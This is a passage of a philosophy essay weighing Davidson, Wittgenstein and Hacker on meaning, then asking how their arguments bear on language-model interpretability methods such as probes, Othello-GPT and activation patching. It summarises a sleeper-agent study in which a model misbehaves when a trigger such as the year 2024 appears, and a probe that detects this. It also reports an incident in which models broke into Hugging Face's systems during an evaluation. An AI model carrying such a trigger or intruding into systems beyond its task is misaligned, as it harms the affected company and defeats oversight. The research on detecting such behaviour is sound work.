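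A truth theory can also treat different types of words differently. As Ludwig points out, the form of a word's axiom shows its type. In the small language about the dog and the cat, the axiom for "Bilo" specified what it refers to, and the axiom for "ne" specified how it changes the truth of a sentence. Ludwig admits that this captures only some of the differences that interested Wittgenstein. Colour words and shape words would get axioms of the same form, although Wittgenstein thought they had different places in the language. A truth theory can also accommodate family resemblance, because a theory of German written in English can include an axiom that "Spiel" applies to something if and only if it is a game, and leave "game" undefined.

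Hacker objects that clauses like this explain nothing. A child who doesn't know the word "purple" learns nothing from hearing that "The curtains are purple" is true if and only if the curtains are purple, though pointing at something purple would help. Hacker is right about the child, but Davidson's interpreter already has a word for purple and wants to know which of the speaker's words matches it.

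The argument from variety is therefore a good argument against the claim that truth conditions are all there is to meaning, but it does little to undermine the more general claim that the meanings of sentences depend systematically on their parts. The variety is also compatible with a metasemantics in which different kinds of facts give different kinds of words their meanings.

### Understanding and calculating

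Some theorists make claims about what happens when people understand each other. Hacker quotes Dummett's statement that understanding a sentence involves "a process of derivation of some kind", and the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that the computations are almost instantaneous and impossible to introspect. Against them, Hacker argues roughly as follows:

1. If hearers understand sentences by calculating their meanings from a theory, then understanding is a process in which they follow the theory's rules.
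2. Understanding is an ability and not a process (§§150, 154, 199).
3. Nobody can follow a rule that is unknown to everyone.
4. Ordinary speakers don't know the rules of such a theory, which linguists and philosophers are still trying to discover.
5. So hearers don't understand sentences by calculating their meanings from a theory.

In support of the second premise, Hacker points out that people don't stop understanding a language when they fall asleep or think about something else. We judge whether someone has understood a remark by what she can do, such as explain it or respond sensibly. In §199 Wittgenstein says that to understand a language is to have mastered a technique.

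The third premise rests on what people use rules for, which is to guide their conduct and to cite when they justify what they did or correct somebody else. They can't do this with a rule hidden in the brain. Nobody could discover that chess players had always been following a rule that none of them had heard of. Wittgenstein says in the *Blue Book* that treating language as a calculus with exact rules is one-sided, because people don't think of rules while they talk and usually can't state them when asked.

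Hacker adds that theorists of this kind say almost nothing about speakers. People often say things they have never said or heard before, and they understand what they are saying. It is implausible that they first work out the meaning of their own sentence from its words.

Davidson can accept nearly all of this. In his 1986 essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, he says that his theory describes an interpreter's ability, not her knowledge or the workings of her brain. Dummett, too, once called a theory of meaning a "theoretical representation of a practical ability", though Hacker doubts that this description is intelligible.

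The ability to understand number words suggests that a systematic theory of meaning could describe what speakers can do even if they never consult it. Anyone who can count in English understands "four hundred and seventy-two thousand and six", even if they have never met it before. About thirty words, with some rules for combining them, are enough to specify what every such expression below a million stands for. This describes the ability accurately, whether or not anyone who has it ever consults the rules.

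Hacker's argument is more effective against Dummett's claim about a process of derivation, but even there it proves less than he thinks. Catching a ball is also an ability, yet the brain may still compute where the ball will land. Such a process could conform to a rule without anyone's following the rule in Hacker's sense. Wittgenstein left room for such processes. In the *Blue Book* he imagines a "mind-model" that would explain what the mind does, and says that the problems it raised would be psychological ones for natural science to solve, though they were not the problems that interested him.

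Hacker also thinks there is no deep problem about how people understand new sentences, since understanding them is no more mysterious than producing them. But this comparison explains neither ability. Davidson argues from learning that an ability to deal with endlessly many sentences must have a finite basis, and his argument applies to speakers as much as to hearers.

### The regress of interpretations

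In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines someone pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The sentence could mean that the object is a pencil, that it is round, wooden or hard, or that there is one of it. The speaker can add more words, but the hearer might misunderstand those too. In §185 of the *Investigations*, a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can restate the rule, but the pupil could interpret the new statement in an unexpected way too.

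These examples lead to an argument against the idea that understanding always involves interpretation:

1. Suppose that understanding an expression always requires interpreting it.
2. To interpret an expression is to put another expression in its place (§201).
3. That only helps someone who understands the new expression.
4. By the first step, she has to interpret the new expression too, and so on without end.
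5. In that case nobody would ever understand anything, but people do.
6. So there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation.

According to §201, people show this kind of grasp in what they call "obeying the rule" and "going against it" in actual cases. A signpost doesn't need an explanatory note, because walkers have been trained to respond to signposts and there is an established custom of using them (§198).

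Hacker directs the argument at Davidson, who had said that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation. According to Hacker, people interpret a remark only when it is unclear or has more than one possible sense, and most remarks aren't like that. He adds that interpretation presupposes some understanding. An English speaker faced with "Olug bashu inden" needs a translation before she has anything to interpret. Hans-Johann Glock, another philosopher who draws on Wittgenstein, argued in 1993 that the theory of radical interpretation leads to an absurd "semantic nihilism", on which words cannot have meanings.

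But Davidson uses "interpretation" more broadly than the restricted sense of §201. For him, to interpret a speaker is to understand what her words mean, which need not involve replacing them with others. When his interpreter does write down a theory, she writes it in a language she already speaks, so she does not need to interpret the theory and the regress never starts. Ludwig finds the same assumption in Wittgenstein, who thought that people can explain a word's meaning only to someone who already has some language.

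If, as this reply implies, the interpreter has to rely on her own language throughout, radical interpretation can't explain what it is for her to understand that language. The regress therefore counts against holistic interpretation as an account of all understanding, but not against the narrower claim that evidence about what someone means, believes and wants has to be assessed together.

In 1982, Saul Kripke drew a more radical conclusion from §201. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit the hypothesis that by "plus" she means addition, but they also fit the hypothesis that she means "quus", an operation that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke argues that no fact makes it true that she means addition. Another rule that she has in mind can't settle it, because she could be following that rule in a deviant way too.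 Her dispositions can't settle it either, because she is disposed to make mistakes, and because addition covers infinitely many cases while her dispositions don't. Kripke concludes that the most we can say is that her answers agree with those of her community.

If Kripke is right, every metasemantics fails, including causal and teleological ones. Ludwig denies that this was Wittgenstein's view. In §201 of the Philosophical Investigations, Wittgenstein goes on to call the paradox a misunderstanding that comes from assuming that every grasp of a rule is an interpretation. Ludwig also thinks Kripke assumes that only facts that don't already involve meaning or thought could constitute meaning. We understand Kripke's argument, so some words do have meaning, and the argument could show at most that meaning can't be reduced to such facts.

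That would still be an important result, because many theories of content are attempts at such a reduction. Their defenders have to explain why "quus" is a worse interpretation than "plus". J. R. G. Williams proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person responds best to her reasons. This suggests an answer, since generalising from past sums to addition is more reasonable than generalising to an operation that changes at 57. But this answer relies on facts about what is reasonable, which a strict reductionist would also want to explain.

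### Communication without a shared language

Davidson was once closer to Wittgenstein's view that language depends on custom. Ludwig reports that Davidson held in lectures in 1970 that speakers know when their sentences are true because they know the conventions of their language. By the mid-1980s, Davidson no longer thought that communication required conventions.

Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* begins with malapropisms, such as "We're all cremated equal", from the radio writer Goodman Ace. Listeners know what this means, although no dictionary gives "created" as a meaning of "cremated" and nobody taught them that use. Davidson asks how this is possible if, as he and many others had assumed, the literal meanings of words have three properties. They are *systematic*, so that the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and structure; they are *shared* by speaker and hearer;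 and they are *prepared*, meaning that speaker and hearer learned the relevant conventions before the conversation.

Malapropisms are a problem for the assumption that meanings are settled before a conversation. A listener begins with a *prior theory*, the way she is ready to interpret the speaker. When he says "cremated" but means "created," she understands him with a *passing theory*, on which "cremated" temporarily means "created." To communicate, they need to share only the passing theory, and they may never use it again. Davidson concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a clearly defined structure that people acquire and then apply to cases, as many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

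This brings Davidson nearer to Wittgenstein in that neither thinks speakers operate a fixed calculus. But Wittgenstein says in §199 that there can't have been only one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule, whereas Davidson allows a word to have a meaning on just one occasion. Davidson therefore needs another way to distinguish correct from incorrect uses. Ludwig explains his answer: a speaker intends her hearers to understand her in a certain way, and makes a mistake if she speaks so that they can't.

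Ludwig doubts that Wittgenstein could have accepted this answer. Davidson thought that intentions cause actions, and Wittgenstein denied that people's reasons cause what they do. How much the two philosophers disagree depends on how one reads Wittgenstein. Glock thinks that Wittgenstein believed language requires conventions, while Åsa Wikforss argues that he wasn't even committed to the claim that meaning something involves following rules. Ludwig finds Wikforss's reading hard to reconcile with §§198–202.

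Some critics thought Davidson had undermined his own project. Bar-On and Risjord (1992), in *Is There Such a Thing as a Language?*, say that his work had encouraged hope for a positive theory of meaning for natural languages, which would seem to be lost if there are no natural languages. Lepore and Ludwig report that Dummett made a similar complaint. *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* (1998) argues that Davidson wasn't radical enough, because malapropisms, nicknames and slips of the tongue undermine the whole idea of explaining meaning with systematic theories.

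Ace's sentence, "We're all cremated equal", suggests that the meaning of a sentence does depend on its words and their arrangement. The listener reinterprets "cremated" as "created" and leaves the other words and the grammar as they were. Without that dependence, it would be hard to explain why this is enough, or why she can then understand "God cremated the heavens and the earth" without further help. Davidson can therefore keep the claims that meanings are systematic and that speaker and hearer share them. But he gives up a good deal, since his theory may now describe one speaker during one conversation, and he has no rules for how a listener gets from her prior theory to the passing one.

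### Where Davidson and Wittgenstein agree

Wittgenstein's arguments are not aimed at holism. He says in the *Blue Book* that "understanding a sentence means understanding a language", and repeats the thought in §199. In §206 he even describes something like radical interpretation. An explorer arrives in a country whose language she does not know at all, and has to decide whether the people there are giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them. Wittgenstein says she interprets the language by relying on the ways of behaving that human beings share.

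In §207 Wittgenstein changes the example. The people go about ordinary activities and make sounds that seem to be speech, and if someone gags them, their activities fall into confusion. But the explorer can find no regular connection between the sounds and what the people do. Wittgenstein says there isn't enough regularity to call this a language. He adds in §242 that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions.

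Ludwig compares this with the principle of charity, which an interpreter can apply only if she and the speaker find the same things similar. In the 1990s Davidson based an argument he called *triangulation* on that point. A child responds in the same way whenever there is a table in front of her. Her response has many causes, including the table, the light it reflects and the stimulation of her eyes. Another person who also finds tables similar notices the pattern, and the causes of his responses and hers meet at the table. Davidson thought that without a second creature there would be no fact about which cause she was responding to.

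These similarities don't amount to a shared theory. According to Ludwig, Davidson said that he had not connected Wittgenstein with radical interpretation until the philosopher Jim Hopkins pointed out the connection. Wittgenstein's explorer wants to know whether the people have a language, while Davidson's interpreter wants to know what would enable her to understand any sentence in it, a question Wittgenstein seems never to have considered. Ludwig also finds nothing in Wittgenstein that corresponds to Davidson's requirement that a speaker be largely rational. Wittgenstein holds that a sentence has its meaning as part of a language and the activities that go with it, but he does not add that an interpreter must work out a complete set of beliefs and desires.

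### An overview in place of a theory

Ludwig traces most of their differences to their aims. Davidson wanted to solve philosophical problems about meaning, and Wittgenstein wanted to free people from them. The *Investigations* contains an argument for Wittgenstein's approach:

1. Philosophical puzzles about meaning arise because people lack a clear view of how they use their own words (§122).
2. The facts that would clear up these puzzles are already familiar (§§109, 126).
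3. An explanatory theory offers hypotheses or new information.
4. So the puzzles call for an arrangement of familiar uses that makes the connections between them plain, and not for an explanatory theory.

Such an arrangement is what Wittgenstein calls an *übersichtliche Darstellung*, or surveyable overview. In the *Blue Book* he considers where thinking takes place. When people think by writing or speaking, we could say that the thinking takes place on the paper or in the mouth just as well as in the head, which seems to be the obvious answer. Because "thinking" is grammatically like "writing", we look for a separate activity with a place of its own. This is like asking where the king in the rules of chess is, as opposed to the wooden kings in chess sets. Comparing the ways people use these words is supposed to remove the puzzle without any discovery about the brain.

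Interpreters of Wittgenstein disagree about what an overview is, and Martin (2016) compares several accounts in *Wittgenstein on Perspicuous Presentations and Grammatical Self-Knowledge*. For Hacker, an overview is a table of the rules for using an expression. Baker once shared this view but came to think that an overview draws attention to a neglected aspect of an expression's use. For example, someone who models her understanding of "mind" on "brain" might notice what "mind" has in common with other words. Hans Sluga thinks that an overview is a simplified model of something too complicated to survey completely. Martin objects that all three attribute philosophical confusion to the complexity of language, whereas §125 suggests that it comes from people getting entangled in their own rules.

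Savickey (2014), in *Wittgenstein and Hacker*, argues that simple language games, like the one with the apples, are themselves overviews. She also notes that Hacker admits Wittgenstein hardly ever produced a table of rules. This is a serious problem for Hacker's account, because Wittgenstein says in §122 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that the concept of an overview is of fundamental significance.

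Scholars also disagree about whether Wittgenstein rejects all theory. Hutchinson distinguishes three ways of reading the *Investigations*. *Doctrinal* readers, including Kripke and Peter Strawson, think it puts forward philosophical theses. *Elucidatory* readers think it clarifies concepts without proposing a theory. *Therapeutic* readers, including Hutchinson and the later Baker, think Wittgenstein clarifies concepts only to free particular people from a picture of how things must be. On the therapeutic reading, his remarks about rules and games are meant to help someone who feels that there must be a theory of meaning to see other possibilities, not to prove that such a theory is impossible.

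Hacker wants a systematic description of our concepts that traces the connections between "meaning", "use", "explanation" and "understanding", but he insists that such a description is not a theory. If Davidson's truth theory only describes what an interpreter can do, however, it too is a systematic description. The dispute is then more about what is worth describing, and whether logic is a good way to describe it, than about whether to have a theory.

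Wittgenstein's second premise is plausible for puzzles about concepts that people already use. But Quine's linguist doesn't know how the people she has met use "Gavagai", so she has no familiar uses to arrange and needs hypotheses and evidence. Davidson's question about what would enable her to understand them doesn't come from confusion about the word "meaning".

Metasemantics is more vulnerable because it concerns what meaning depends on, and some philosophers who study this may be looking for an object just because "meaning" is a noun. But a philosopher can ask why a word means what it does without looking for such an object, just as an anthropologist can study table manners without looking for an object called "manners". A Wittgensteinian who thinks this philosopher is confused has to find the confusion in her particular answer. Claiming in advance that every answer must be confused would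 be advancing a general thesis about meaning, and Wittgenstein said he was not offering any.

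## Whether the Wittgensteinian objections apply to language models

Wittgenstein and Hacker were writing about people, and not all of their objections apply to language models. Hacker argued that speakers can't follow rules that nobody knows. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar algorithm in a network can agree, because she claims only that the network runs the algorithm, which she can check. Wittgenstein's point about mental images is a more serious objection. He thought that a red image in someone's mind is just another sign, which needs a use before it means anything. If the same is true of a feature in Claude's activations, finding the feature doesn't explain why Claude's word "bridge" is about a bridge.

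Philosophers who apply Wittgenstein to AI have mostly asked whether machines think, understand or communicate. *Introduction* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025), the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, dates the previous concentrated study to 1998. Two recent papers come closer to interpretability. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024; English version 2026) criticises the hope of fully explaining "black box" algorithms. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that no internal model of the world, however rich, could give a machine's words their meaning. Neither paper is mainly about probes or labelled features, so the Wittgensteinian case against those is reconstructed from related arguments and Wittgenstein's own remarks.

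### Taking part in language games

Wittgenstein says in §360 of the *Investigations* that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. Some readers have found an argument against thinking machines here. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a reconstruction by Casey:

1. We can say that something thinks only if it is a human being or sufficiently like one.
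2. Machines are not sufficiently like human beings.
3. So we cannot say that machines think.

Casey finds the argument weaker than it looks. It rules out thinking machines permanently only if its second step is that machines could *never* be sufficiently like us, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance. If the step is only about existing machines, evidence could show it to be false.

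In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, Raleigh argues that the evidence would concern behaviour. He reads Wittgenstein as allowing that a machine of any material could count as thinking if its words and deeds fitted together in the regular, intelligible way that ours do. Wittgenstein remarks that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. The dog's behaviour is too simple to express such a belief. A chatbot can write at length about the day after tomorrow, but it takes no actions that could fit with what it writes. Coding agents are a harder case, because when one writes that it will run the tests, an observer can see whether it does. Wittgenstein's explorer in §207 looked for this kind of connection between words and actions and failed to find it.

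Some philosophers conclude that machines can join our language games. Penco cites Neumayer's suggestion that by interacting with robots we may embed them in our form of life, meaning the shared activities and responses that give words their point. Neumayer relies on a remark in which Wittgenstein imagines that someone produces information automatically and other people treat it like any other information. Many people already treat chatbots' output this way. They follow a chatbot's directions to the Golden Gate Bridge, and complain if the directions are wrong. On this view, "bridge" means the same thing in a chatbot's directions as in a person's.

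That conclusion about the word seems right, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is a participant. People also follow road signs and complain when the signs are wrong, and a road sign isn't a participant. Someone who wants to count the chatbot as one has to point to something more, such as its ability to answer the complaint.

Penco thinks that if understanding a language is mastering a technique, as §199 suggests, it is hard to deny that chatbots have mastered one. He adds that their technique is very different from ours. Children learn from relatively little language, with the help of their bodies, their emotions and the things around them, whereas models start from an enormous amount of finished text. Models may also group things in ways that people can't grasp as they grasp their own concepts. If so, an English label on a feature may fit only roughly, even if the model uses the corresponding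 English word correctly.

### Asymmetric communication

Fenoglio defends the opposite reading, on which models share no form of life with us and their words have meaning only in our use of them. He combines Wittgenstein with Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the ways in which speakers hold each other to what they say, and with two theorists of communication, Niklas Luhmann and Elena Esposito. His argument is roughly this:

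1. Words are meaningful, and sentences correct or incorrect, only within a practice whose members take on commitments and answer for them.
2. Communication is complete when the receiver interprets an utterance, whatever went on inside the sender.
3. People interpret what language models write, but the models take on no commitments.
4. So people and models do communicate, but the meaning and the responsibility are entirely on the human side.

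Fenoglio calls this *asymmetric communication* and defines it by three conditions. Only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. He thinks these conditions hold however capable the model is, though they are easier to forget when the model is more fluent.

Other Wittgensteinians go further, and Fenoglio reports that Bottazzi and colleagues consider conversation between people and models an illusion of communication, because models lose track of the subject when a conversation includes negations and contradictions. This objection is about performance, so it could fail for better models. Fenoglio replies that people can keep track of the subject for both sides.

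Raleigh discusses an example from Wittgenstein that gives Fenoglio some support. Suppose a calculating machine came into existence by accident, and an animal walking over its keys made it display the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein says that such signs are mathematics because of their use *outside* mathematics. People use "500" to count chairs and pay bills, and nothing inside the machine could replace that use.

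But Fenoglio's third condition is mistaken because it rests on a confusion between what a sentence means and how it is received. The words of a letter lost in the post still have meaning, although nobody has read them, because they have an established use in English. The same should hold for a page of a model's output that nobody reads. Fenoglio can say that the page has made no difference to any conversation, but it doesn't follow that its words are meaningless. Wittgenstein located meaning in the practice of using words, and that practice exists whether or not anybody reads a particular page.

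The claim that capability makes no difference is also less impressive than it sounds, because it follows from Fenoglio's criterion for having commitments. He takes this to mean occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and he says he chose the criterion because no behavioural evidence could establish that it is met. A model therefore can't gain such a position by performing well, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

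### Models of the world inside the machine

Fenoglio's argument about internal representations starts from proposals for future AI. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the world, while Ben Goertzel wants systems that build explicit symbolic descriptions of it. Fenoglio thinks both proposals repeat the mistake of the *Tractatus*, which treated picturing the world as the general form of meaning. An internal model is like a map, and adding detail to a map does not make it able to read maps.

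LeCun's defenders can reply that his systems keep what matters for the task and discard the rest, much as people do. Fenoglio answers that the designer chooses the task, so nothing in the system settles whether it has discarded the right things. Harding's criteria for representation raise the same issue, because they make content relative to a task that the researcher stipulates.

This shows that the standard of correctness can come from outside the system, but a state can still have content by such a standard. A petrol gauge can wrongly show a full tank only because people built it to show how much petrol there is. Fenoglio could agree and point out that drivers read the gauge. But nobody had read feature 31164353 before Anthropic's researchers found it, and it was presumably already affecting what Claude wrote. Fenoglio has to say that until they found it, the feature had effects but no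 content. A theorist who explains content by what later layers do with a state would say that the researchers discovered content it already had.

Fenoglio makes the same argument about experiments in which Lindsey injected representations of known concepts into models' activations and tested whether the models could report them. They sometimes could, though unreliably. Fenoglio argues that this establishes a causal link between internal states and reports but shows nothing about commitments. He is right about commitments, but a causal link is much of what an interpretability researcher wants to know about.

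### Black-box algorithms and rules

Demichelis objects to looking for the rules by which a network applies words. His targets are LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. LIME might show, for example, which pixels led a classifier to label a picture "wolf" and not "husky". His argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write down rules for tasks such as recognising a cat.
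2. They trained the networks by showing them examples, much as people teach words by pointing.
3. Any rule for applying a word would need a further rule for applying it, and so on without end.
4. So no rule explains why a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog, and the search for one can't succeed.

Demichelis concludes that we should stop hoping for complete explanations and settle for partial interpretations. He even says it makes no sense to ask why a particular neuron gives a certain result or how it influences a decision.

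Demichelis's own example counts against that last claim. A classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. He compares this to the linguist's uncertainty about "gavagai". But people found the error by checking which parts of the picture influenced the decision. Someone could check a neuron's influence in the same way, by changing its activation and seeing whether the label changes.

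The regress concerns what makes an application of a word correct. We can still explain what causes a network to apply the word, and the network's weights determine this exactly. Demichelis is more convincing when he says that a complete description of the calculations might not help anybody understand them. He points out that the papers introducing LIME and SHAP both rely on human judgement to decide whether an explanation is intelligible, so an explanation's success depends partly on its audience.

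### Whether anything inside need correspond to thought

Wittgenstein sometimes doubted that there was anything inside people for an interpreter to find. In *Zettel* (§§608–611), he says no supposition seems more natural to him than that no brain process is correlated with thinking, which would make it impossible to read someone's thoughts from their brain. Klagge dates these remarks to late 1947 in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*. Wittgenstein compares thought to seeds that always produce the same kind of plant as their parent, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant that will grow from it. A botanist could predict the plant only from the seed's history. He also asks why our nervous system must have stored a trace of a man we met years ago for us to recognise him now.

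Raleigh considers milder interpretations and rejects them. Wittgenstein says that if his suggestion upsets our concept of causality, it is high time something did. So he seems to mean that order in thought and speech could arise from disorder in the brain. Raleigh finds this incredible given modern neuroscience.

The suggestion that text emerges from chaos is false of language models, whatever its merits for brains. Engineers with access to a model can record every step by which it produces a text, including any random choice of token. Two copies with the same weights and the same input will assign the same probability to each possible next token, apart from small rounding differences.

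It doesn't follow that the computations divide up in the same way as meanings. A network might have one group of states that is active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up in driving directions and another that is active when it comes up in film plots, with both also active for many unrelated things. Every word the network wrote about the bridge would have a complete causal explanation, yet no state would correspond to the bridge. This resembles one of the milder interpretations that Raleigh rejects, which takes Wittgenstein to mean only that no single structure in the brain is present whenever someone has a given thought. That interpretation may be too mild to fit Wittgenstein's text, but it describes a real possibility for a language model.

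In the *Blue Book*, over a decade earlier, Wittgenstein was more accommodating. He allowed people to speak of "observing thought in our brain" if they explained what experience would justify saying so. He imagined that experiments had established which brain processes went with which thoughts, so an observer could identify the thoughts by examining the processes. A probe works in nearly the same way. Researchers train it on text whose subject they already know, then test it on new text. If they say that an activation "represents" the bridge and mean that it passes this test, Wittgenstein's view in the *Blue Book* gives no reason to object.

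Wittgenstein would object to the claim that the test explains what makes the model's words correct or incorrect. In the 1930s he considered the idea that the meaning of a sign is its effect on a mechanism, as the holes in a pianola's paper roll make it play certain notes. But a pianola in bad repair might hiss and bang instead. We could say that the meaning is the effect on a pianola in *good* repair, but then we need to know what it ought to play, and we can't learn that from its present workings. This is a serious objection to reading content off a network's activations alone. It is less serious for theories that also appeal to a training history or a task, and Raleigh notes that Millikan offered her theory of functions partly as an answer to it.

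### Parts and wholes

Wittgenstein says in §281 that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, hears or is conscious. Hacker and the neuroscientist M. R. Bennett based an objection to much of neuroscience on this remark. They argue that scientists who say a brain thinks, remembers or decides are applying to a part of a person what makes sense only of the whole person. *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, a review of their book of the same name, reports that they consider such statements senseless rather than false. Bennett and Hacker's (2006) *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* compares the brain to a component of a clock, which helps the clock to keep time but does not keep time itself.

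This is a good objection to saying that a feature of a language model *believes* something or that a layer *decides* what to write. Interpretationists can agree, since they attribute beliefs to the whole system and don't require an internal state to match each one. The objection doesn't apply to saying that a feature *represents* something, because part of a system can represent something, as a blue line on a map represents a river.

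Bennett and Hacker have a different argument against the claim that the brain encodes information. A code requires conventions that the people who write and read it agree on, and neurons have none. Scientists can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the tree hasn't encoded its age. Bennett and Hacker would presumably say that a language model hasn't encoded the subject of a text either, even if a probe can recover it from the model's activations.

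The comparison leaves out that a model may use the information in its activations to choose the next word, whereas a tree makes no use of the record of its age in its rings. Harding's criteria require researchers to show that the model does use the information. Such use still isn't a convention, so "encode" has a new sense here. Bennett and Hacker say that scientists are free to introduce new concepts. They criticize Daniel Dennett, who says that parts of the brain "sort of" believe things, for not explaining what follows from such a statement. Harding does explain what follows from hers, for instance that removing the information should make the model perform worse.

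Bennett and Hacker also deny that whole computers think or calculate, though they recognise that saying computers do so doesn't confuse a part with the whole. They compare computers to slide rules and filing cabinets, which give results or store information without understanding anything. The comparison is weak for a system that can explain its calculation and correct it when challenged. Their own treatment of children suggests a more generous standard. A little girl may hardly know what doctors do, but if she says that Daddy is a doctor and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, she believes in an attenuated sense that he is one. Bennett and Hacker object that parts of a brain can't answer questions or look under the sofa for a cat. A chatbot can at least produce answers, and a coding agent can open a file to look for a bug. This standard gives some support for attributing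 attenuated beliefs to the system, but none for attributing them to its features.

### What a Wittgensteinian can accept

A Wittgensteinian can accept any finding about causes. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes several uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability, and the narrowest technical use requires a causal claim. "Turning up this feature makes Claude write about the bridge" is a causal claim, and it doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

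A Wittgensteinian can also welcome comparisons of use. The passages that activate the bridge feature, some about the Golden Gate Bridge and others about different bridges and monuments, seem to share a family resemblance. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is then a convenient abbreviation for a list of these passages, and a critic who objects that it doesn't fit every case is asking for a common element that need not exist.

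A Wittgensteinian would not say that the feature gives Claude's word "bridge" its meaning, because the meaning of the model's words doesn't depend on what researchers find inside it. If they searched the network and found no feature for the bridge, nobody would conclude that Claude's directions to the bridge had been about something else.

A Wittgensteinian who refuses to attribute content to a model's internal states can still explain some of its errors. In Harding's example, an internal state leads BERT to treat the noun "waltzes" as a verb. The Wittgensteinian can say that the state causes this treatment, and that it is a mistake by our standard, English grammar. This explanation makes the same predictions as Harding's. In cases like this, she and Harding disagree largely about whether to use the word "represents".

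The disagreement matters more when a system does something nobody asked for. Fenoglio discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. He says the models adopted no goal of their own but pursued the one they had been given in a way nobody had foreseen, and that people remain accountable. He may be right about accountability, but his description includes a claim about what the models were pursuing, and a researcher who wants to prevent similar incidents needs to know how to establish such claims.

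## How interpretability research describes models piece by piece

Interpretability researchers usually investigate an internal state without first deciding what the model as a whole means, believes or wants. They pick a state, guess what it stands for and test the guess. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. For example, researchers can observe that a state is active when a text mentions bridges, or they can change the state and see whether the model writes something different.

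### Probes

Researchers train a probe to predict a property from a model's activations, usually those of a single layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total. Researchers then test the probe on new texts, and if its predictions are usually right, they infer that the activations carry information about the property.

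*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, warns against inferring too much from a successful probe. A probe for parts of speech may be picking up how common a word is, since the two are correlated. Later layers may never use the information the probe finds. A very complicated probe may even compute the property itself from activations that don't usefully encode it. The survey therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the activations.

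One such test, amnesic probing, dates from 2021. It removes from an activation whatever a linear probe was relying on. If h is the activation and w is the probe's list of weights, the new activation is:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has only two numbers, h = (5, 1), and that w = (1, 1). The probe's total is 5 + 1 = 6. Dividing by ‖w‖², which is 2, gives 3, so we subtract 3 × (1, 1) and get h′ = (2, −2). The total is now 0, as it would be for any other activation after the same treatment, so the probe can no longer tell texts apart. As in Harding's test for use, researchers then check whether the model does its task worse. If it does as well as before, the information may still have been useful, because the network may contain a second copy.

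A probe can also predict very well even when its label isn't justified. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a sign that the year is 2024. They wrote pairs of short dialogues in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes" and used the resulting direction to score new inputs. A randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input more than 99% of the time.

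The probe's success as an alarm is poor evidence that this direction represents "I am doing something dangerous". MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered inputs differ so much from ordinary ones that many directions would separate them, in which case the topic of the dialogues may have had little to do with the result. This doesn't make the probe a worse alarm, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a safety filter only has to detect the danger.

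### Othello-GPT

Researchers can test a label more severely when they know exactly how changing the state should change the model's behaviour. The standard example, from 2023, is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. On a board of 64 squares, a player must place a tile so that it traps one or more of the opponent's tiles in a straight line between the new tile and another of the player's own. The trapped tiles then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of tiles all over the board.

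As Chalmers describes the experiment, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. One probe could detect from the activations whether there was a black tile on the square e4. The researchers could check its output because the moves in a game determine the position. They then changed an activation pattern corresponding to a black tile on e4 into one corresponding to a white tile, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a board with a white tile there.

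An invented position shows why this is good evidence. Suppose it is Black's turn, with black tiles on d4 and e4, white tiles on d5 and e5, and nothing on the other squares:

| | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | black | black | |
| **5** | | white | white | |
| **6** | | | | |

Black has four legal moves: c6, d6, e6 and f6. If the tile on e4 were white, c6 and e6 would be illegal, because both rely on a black tile at e4. But f4 would become legal, because a tile there would trap e4 against d4. d6 and f6 would be legal either way. So if a state represents the colour of the tile on e4, changing that state should make the network less likely to play c6 or e6 and more likely to play f4, while d6 and f6 should remain available. An intervention that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to have this effect.

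Researchers can run this test without interpreting the whole network, but they must assume something about what the network is doing. The change supports the label only if the network is supposed to make legal moves. If it had learned to make illegal ones, a new preference for f4 would suggest that the state still stood for a black tile. Othello-GPT's training establishes that it is supposed to make legal moves. Harding's criteria likewise made content relative to a task. It is less obvious which task a researcher should assume for a chatbot that serves many purposes.

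### Patching and fact editing

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version called *causal tracing* to look for the place where a model stores a fact. Chalmers explains the procedure with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in":

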